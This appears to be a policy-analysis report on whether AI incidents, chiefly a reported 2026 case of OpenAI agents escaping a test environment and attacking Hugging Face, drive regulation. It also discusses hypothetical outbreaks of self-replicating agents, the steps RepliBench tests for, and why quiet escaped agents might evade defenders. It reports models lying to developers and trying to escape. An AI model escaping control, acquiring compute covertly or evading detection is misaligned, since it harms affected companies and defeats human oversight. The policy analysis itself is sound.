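Warnings from inside the industry are harder to separate from the incident. In an open letter on 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 employees of AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In September Amodei, Altman and other company leaders publicly supported a slowdown, and in November Amodei outlined the legislation he wanted. Several researchers at Anthropic also put the chance of AI killing everyone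 within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hawley mentioned their warning in the letter announcing his inquiry into the hack.

These warnings may partly be a result of the incident rather than a separate cause of the accord. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report says the leaders wanted a slowdown because of both general safety concerns and past incidents. If the attack led Altman to speak out and his statement influenced the White House, the attack contributed indirectly to the accord. But the industry had been worried about AI for years, and its leaders might have spoken out in September anyway because their models were improving quickly.

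The November elections changed which politicians would decide what happened next, and AI had become an election issue for other reasons. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) found that people in both parties worried about jobs as well as human control of AI, and reported that data centres had become prominent in major races. Lieu's promotion may do more for his bill than anything else in the autumn. It is hard to credit the attack with much of this.

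Asking what would probably have happened without the incident gives a rough estimate of its effect.

| Response | Likely outcome without the incident |
|---|---|
| Letters from attorneys general, Alabama's subpoena, the California lawsuit | Would not have happened in this form |
| Hawley's inquiry and hearing | Perhaps a more general hearing on AI risks |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably introduced, with much less attention |
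| FRONTIER Act | Probably introduced, since a draft already existed |
| White House accord | Unclear, because company leaders were also asking for government action |

The incident's clearest effect was to focus officials' attention on one company and one kind of failure. It had less effect on the proposals, because legislators had already written much of what they introduced. The incident might still lead to a new law, as the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths led to the 1938 drug rules, but it is too early to know.

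### How does the incident score on the five features?

| Feature | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | Low | The main victim was a company |
| Vivid harm | Low to medium | There was little to photograph, but the story was easy to imagine |
| Clear blame | High | OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible |
| Novelty | High | Agents attacked a company without anyone telling them to |
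| Ready-made proposals | Medium | Bills existed, but the best-known one may not cover such tests |

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, was an active victim, but his position differed from a bereaved parent's. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, and for the details of the hack so others could study them. OpenAI could meet both requests without a new law. No family had a reason to spend a year persuading undecided members of Congress, as Megan Garcia and Elliston Berry's family did for bills in California and Washington.

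The harm was not visible, but people still pictured it through films. Participants in the Engagious groups compared the incident to *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*, partly because the script had mentioned science fiction. These comparisons make the story easy to remember, but they could also make it easier to dismiss as fiction or lead people to imagine a much greater loss of control than occurred.

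Few people doubted that OpenAI was responsible, but they disagreed about what it had done wrong. Some thought the agents had become so capable that ordinary precautions no longer worked, which supports slowing AI development. Others thought OpenAI had neglected basic security, which supports stricter testing rules and liability. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, takes the second view and argues that journalists accepted a dramatic account that suited the industry. Higgins says the agents were not properly restricted and followed a logical path to an outside server. The attorneys general also blamed poor controls, but they considered the incident just as alarming. Supporters of either explanation could vote for a law on testing, so the disagreement may not prevent one.

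Whether the Hugging Face attack was new depends on what people count as the first case. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system planning and carrying out an attack of this kind. Sysdig had reported JadePuffer's automated attacks three weeks earlier, but those served human criminals. The Mythos model that Anthropic described in April had escaped only because testers told it to try, and it did nothing without instructions except post on web pages. The Hugging Face incident had a high signal value because it combined an escape, an attack on another company and many agents working together, even though each part had a precedent.

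The incident's scores resemble those of Three Mile Island, which also involved a new technology, a company to blame and no visible victims. But the nuclear regulator could respond to that accident by itself, and no American agency has similar authority over how AI companies run their tests. The Commerce Department's export controls show that the government can sometimes restrict a model, but they were not designed to make test environments safer. Most of what officials wanted after July therefore needed either the companies' consent or a majority in Congress, and by December only the companies had agreed.

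## Would a first outbreak of self-sustaining AI agents drive reform?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could switch them off, which a company could not do in an outbreak of rogue AI agents. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technologies. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), he describes how such an outbreak might start. An agent could get computing power from a cloud company by paying for it or by using someone's account without the owner noticing. It could then hack more machines or find money to keep itself going.

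Black, Stickland and colleagues use a set of tasks called RepliBench to test models for four abilities that a self-sustaining agent would need. The agent would have to obtain resources, copy the model's weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) out of its developer's systems, install them on other computers, and stay there for a long time. The second step is unnecessary if the weights are already free to download.

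The politics would also differ. After a failed test, a company can fix its procedures, publish a report and tell people that the problem is over. An outbreak could continue while legislators argued about it. If the person who started it had disappeared, it might have no owner, and a Senate committee might have nobody obvious to question.

### Has it happened yet?

By early December 2026, no outbreak of self-sustaining AI agents had been publicly confirmed. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that agents had already broken out of test environments and into other people's systems, but that full escape was still hypothetical. At the end of November, Miner (2026) sorted the year's headlines into four groups in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*: the Hugging Face incident, tests that Anthropic and a partner had set up wrongly, a trust problem between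 the coding tool Cursor and the computers it runs on, and a controlled study that used a decoy. None of these involved self-sustaining agents.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that there hasn't been one. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

The technical barriers are also falling. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on whether small models could copy themselves across cheap internet-connected devices. They could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Stronger models managed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of the year if they kept improving at the usual rate.

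An outbreak doesn't require agents with aims of their own. An agent that somebody told to make money could keep trying to make money after that person had lost control of it. Some experts think talk of "rogue" AI is misleading, and they may be right about the Hugging Face hack. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that OpenAI's agents did what their training rewarded, in a test environment with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne called the hack negligence.

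### A crisis that builds up slowly

An outbreak would meet only some of Birkland's criteria for a focusing event. It would be rare, and people could reasonably see it as a sign of possible future harm. But it might build up over weeks and spread across many countries, and cloud companies and security researchers would probably know about it before the public did.

DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 failed the same three criteria but still dominated the agenda. It was not sudden, it was not concentrated in one area or group, and American health officials knew of it at least a week before most of the public. They compared disease outbreaks from 1995 to August 2020 with mentions in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times*, and estimated that each additional 1.7 million COVID-19 cases raised mentions in Congress by almost 70 per cent and newspaper stories by more than 300 per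 cent. These figures are rough because COVID-19 existed in only the last three of the 103 quarters studied.

Congress passed 11 laws on COVID-19 between March and August 2020, and the first became law two days after its introduction. The laws paid for testing, treatment and economic relief, or relaxed the rules of existing programmes. None tried to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues expected broader reform once the crisis had passed, and Congress did pass a law on pandemic preparedness in December 2022, almost three years after the first American case.

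They suggest classifying crises by how fast the cases build up and how long the effects last.

| | Cases build up slowly | Cases build up fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Short crisis** | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s: little attention in Washington | SARS, 2003: a burst of attention that soon fades |
| **Long crisis** | Avian flu in the 2000s: time to prepare | COVID-19: several policy windows, used mostly for relief |

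Avian flu is the most encouraging example for advocates of prevention. The virus never spread easily between people, but specialists could track the rising number of cases, and American officials used the time to revise their emergency plans and the liability rules for vaccines. A slow crisis can therefore lead to preparation if someone is tracking it.

An AI outbreak could start like avian flu and end up like COVID-19. Zhou and Freeman think that agents on small devices might take days to double in number. If one copy doubled every five days, there would be 64 copies after a month, about 4,000 after two months and about 262,000 after three, though in practice growth would slow as the agents ran out of vulnerable devices. The outbreak would be a matter for specialists for the first two months but could be a crisis by the end of the third.

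During the pandemic, public attention jumped at milestones such as 100,000 deaths, which were known because health departments kept count. Nobody has a similar duty to count copies of an AI agent, so the public would more likely react to an announcement or to something visibly breaking. Either could come suddenly even if the outbreak had grown slowly. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, had been under way for days before anyone outside the companies heard about it.

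### Why the longest-lasting agents might be the quietest

There are no populations of escaped agents to study, so this argument rests on reasoning rather than research findings. People have a reason to hunt down agents that crash computers or empty bank accounts, but not agents that use a little spare computing power. After a while, most of the agents still running would be the ones that had caused the least trouble, even if none of them had tried to hide.

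Suppose 1,000 groups of agents get loose, half of them noisy and half quiet. Each week, defenders remove half of the remaining noisy groups but only 5 per cent of the quiet ones. After eight weeks, about two noisy groups and 332 quiet ones are left.

In the first week, though, the defenders would remove 250 noisy groups and only 25 quiet ones. The first outbreak the public heard about would therefore probably be a noisy one that defenders had already stopped. Officials might conclude that outbreaks are easy to spot and don't last, even though most of the surviving agents would be a kind they had never seen.

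The argument depends on copies behaving like the original and on quiet agents being able to support themselves. Computing costs money, and stolen computing shows up on somebody's bill. Defenders who find one copy can search for the same files elsewhere. If quiet agents earn less, they may also spread more slowly, so the difference in survival might not matter much.

Ordinary malware gives some support to the idea that an outbreak could spread widely without driving reform. Conficker, a computer worm that appeared in 2008, infected millions of machines and was still circulating years later, long after its makers seemed to have lost interest. It did little damage for the number of machines it infected. Companies and researchers formed a working group to contain it, but Congress did not pass a law in response.

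### What would a successful warning shot need?

People who doubt that a warning shot will lead to strong AI regulation point out that many conditions have to be met. These conditions partly overlap with the five features of an incident.

| Condition | What it means | Closest feature |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The incident has to happen at all | None |
| Timely | It happens early enough to prevent something worse | None |
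| Visceral | It makes a strong impression on people | Identifiable victims, vivid harm |
| Sudden | The effects arrive together, so people don't get used to them | None, but Birkland's definition requires it |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to change their minds | Novelty |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Clear blame, in part |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | None |
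| Response available | Somebody has a workable policy ready | Ready-made proposals |

Everyone might agree that AI agents caused an outbreak and still disagree about which person or company should be held responsible.

Backlash is probably the hardest condition to meet, because an attack by AI can also be a reason to build more AI. After Chinese hackers used Claude in 2025, Anthropic argued that the same abilities that helped the attackers made the model essential for defence. Republican legislatures followed similar logic when they loosened gun laws after mass shootings. But backlash is necessary only for stopping or slowing AI development. A law requiring companies to report escaped agents could pass without it.

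A long list of conditions can also make reform look less likely than it is. If each of the eight conditions had a 70 per cent chance and all were independent, the chance of meeting every one would be about 6 per cent. But some of them tend to occur together, since an incident that shocks people is also likely to be sudden and unexpected. Policy can also change without all eight being met. Regulators acted after Three Mile Island although the harm was invisible.

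Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they make a broader case against waiting for a warning. They write that AI models had already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that hardly anyone reacted. They expect each new attempt to seem like old news. They also think that any AI clumsy enough to cause a disaster and then lose would be much weaker than superintelligence, and that companies could present a smarter model as the solution.

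Their main precedent is COVID-19. Some experts had warned for years about accidents in laboratories that make viruses more dangerous, and after the pandemic many thought such an accident might have caused it. Governments still did not agree to ban the research. The website acknowledges in a note that the United States had moved towards cutting off public funding for it by 2025, but that was five years later.

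The reaction to the Hugging Face incident counts partly against this view, because officials did not ignore it, although they hadn't passed a law by December. COVID-19 is also a poor guide to an incident with a known cause, because scientists still dispute where the virus came from. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves give a counterexample. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They say a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government were ready to use it. Their argument is close to Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs.

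### Could leaders act without a disaster?

Others who worry about AI think the comparison with oil spills and plane crashes is wrong. Politicians could safely wait for an oil spill before regulating tankers because the spill wouldn't kill them, but a single AI disaster might kill everyone, including the people in charge. On this view, if leaders come to believe this, they will treat AI like the threat of war and act beforehand, just as governments took the atomic bomb seriously before anyone had exploded one.

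Leaders would have to believe in the danger before they acted on it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a day to say hello. Amodei found policymakers hard to persuade while the most radical effects of AI had not yet appeared.

The atomic bomb is also an awkward example. The American government responded to the danger by building the bomb before Germany could. Plans for international control came only after Hiroshima, and they failed. The first treaty to limit nuclear tests dates from 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders who feared for their lives might likewise speed up AI development to beat a rival. COVID-19 put Boris Johnson in intensive care and Donald Trump in hospital, but neither government made preventing the next pandemic its priority that year.

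Still, none of the accidents that political scientists usually study threatened the legislators themselves, so those cases can't rule out that such a threat would change how legislators vote.

### Making regulation a normal subject

A more modest view is that incidents matter because they get people talking about regulation they used to dismiss. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Newsweek that disclosing errors and "independent AI actions" would affect how companies behave and increase demand for regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing and might now work with Democrats on AI safety.

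The events after July fit this view better than the others. But discussion only changes the political agenda, and it can go on for years without leading to a law. Cohen himself expected the Trump administration to veto whatever Congress passed, and doubted that enough Republicans would join the Democrats to override the veto.

### Three possible outbreaks

Some outbreaks could push lawmakers to act much more than others. The ratings below are judgements based on the earlier cases. For the third scenario, they apply if the agents broke into business computers but injured no one.

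| Feature | Agents pay for computing by fraud | Agents disrupt a hospital | Investigators trace agents to one named company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | Low | High | Low |
| Vivid harm | Low | High | Low to medium |
| Clear blame | Low | Medium | High |
| Novelty | Medium | Medium | High |
| Ready-made proposals | Low | Medium | Medium |

**Fraud.** If the agents supported themselves through card fraud, thousands of people might each lose a small amount, and most would get it back from their banks. There would be no dramatic footage. Police would look for a human fraudster, and if they didn't find one, people would probably assume the criminal had got away. Experts would have to convince everyone else that this familiar crime had a new cause, with no human behind it. The closest existing proposal, identity checks for people who rent computers, has no large campaign behind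 it. Banks and cloud companies would probably tighten their own checks, and Congress would do nothing.

If the outbreak hit a hospital, television would show ambulances turning back, and any death would have an identifiable victim. It could be hard to prove that the agents caused the death. In 2020 a woman died after a ransomware attack forced a hospital in Düsseldorf to send her to another city, but prosecutors could not show that the delay had killed her. Blame gets only a medium rating because the hospital's own security might have been poor. Novelty also gets a medium rating because criminals have been attacking hospitals for years.

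WannaCry, a worm that spread by itself in May 2017, gives some idea of the likely response to an outbreak. It disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts in England, and the government responded largely by spending more on the health service's computer security. The United States has a similar proposal ready, in the draft rules on stricter security for medical data that its health department published in January 2025. An outbreak in a hospital could therefore lead to quick action that had little to do with AI agents.

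If the agents came from **one named company**, the victims would be other businesses, as in the Hugging Face incident, and the harm would be hard to picture unless a familiar service went down. But everyone would know whom to blame, and agents that their own maker couldn't switch off would be new. Most existing proposals put duties on AI developers, so legislators could start from those. The rating is only medium because those proposals would do more to prevent the next outbreak than to end this one.

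This scenario seems the most likely to produce a law about AI, even though the hospital scenario would upset people more. The company could apologise and pay for the damage, but it could not end the problem, and each new discovery of surviving agents would put the company back in the news. The scenarios could also merge. If agents committed fraud for months and then shut down a hospital, and investigators traced them to a well-known company, the incident would rate highly on almost every factor except the availability of ready-made proposals.

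### What was ready at the end of 2026?

Lawmakers had more to draw on than they did before July. The most ambitious addition, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines five principles for legislation. But most of the AI rules and proposals assume that a developer controls its model.

| Law or proposal | Status | Who has to act | Would it reach agents with no operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
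| EU AI Act, incident reports | In force | Developers of the most capable models | Only if somebody traces the agents to a covered model |
| SB 53, California | In force, with changes under discussion | Developers of the largest models | Rarely |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | In force | Prosecutors | No, though it might reach a company that let them loose |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Large developers | Only copies that the company can still control |
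| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies that signed | No |
| Amodei's outline | No bill yet | Frontier developers | Only through reports, if somebody traces the agents |
| Warrants to clean up hacked computers | Available since 2016 | Judges and the FBI | Yes, on hacked computers in the United States |
| Identity checks for cloud customers | Proposed in 2024 for foreign customers | Cloud companies | Partly, if the agents rent their computers |

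The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to regulators. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by LawAI, a research institute on AI law, explains why this requirement might not cover an outbreak. The law defines a serious incident by harms such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of a secure system, but the guidelines don't bind the courts. It is also unclear how far the law applies to models that a company uses only internally.

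OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the European regulators, but not an earlier one in May 2026. In that incident, its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. If a reporting duty leaves companies this much room for interpretation, regulators may not hear about the small early cases that would be the best warning of an outbreak.

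California's SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The small models that might spread across cheap devices take far fewer calculations to train. An executive order directs state agencies to recommend a new definition that would cover incidents like the Hugging Face hack. LawAI suggests requiring developers to report any autonomous cyberattack by their models, even if it does no harm, and giving the state power to investigate. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also puts its reporting duty on large developers.

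All of these duties depend on a developer knowing what its model has done. If someone else downloads a model and changes it, the original developer may never learn what the modified version does.

The main federal law against hacking has a different problem. Prosecutors could argue that it applies to a company whose agents break into other people's computers, but the courts have not settled whether the company is responsible for break-ins it didn't intend. LawAI wants Congress to extend the law to developers and deployers who recklessly cause such break-ins. That could discourage careless operators, but it would not remove any agents.

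Under Amodei's outline, companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents attributed to it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block a release or even internal training. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The other two principles would limit how far AI can improve itself without people and how fast the whole industry moves. Anthropic (2026) had published a longer framework in June that also lists loss of control among the risks to test for.

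These measures might well prevent an outbreak that starts inside a large AI company. They would do much less to prevent one that starts with a model already on the internet, since the government can't block a release that has already happened. They also had few declared supporters, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

Measures that target the computers agents run on are the most likely to reach agents with no operator. Since 2016, American judges have been able to issue a single warrant covering hacked computers in many districts. In 2023 the FBI used its legal powers to take over Qakbot, a network of more than 700,000 infected computers, and sent them a file that removed the malware. This worked because the computers received their instructions from central servers. Zhou and Freeman warn that agents carrying their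 own model might have no central point to shut off.

If agents rent their computers, cloud companies could check who is paying. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required these companies to verify foreign customers, mainly to keep track of foreign hackers and AI developers. An agent using a stolen American identity would pass that check. Extending the rule to all customers, and requiring companies to cut off accounts that nobody can vouch for, would be more useful against an outbreak, but it would impose new costs on every cloud company and honest customer. Advocates have not spent years persuading cloud companies to accept such a rule.

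Many of the computers running the agents would be abroad, where American warrants don't apply. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This could help if agents spread to Chinese computers and someone there noticed them.
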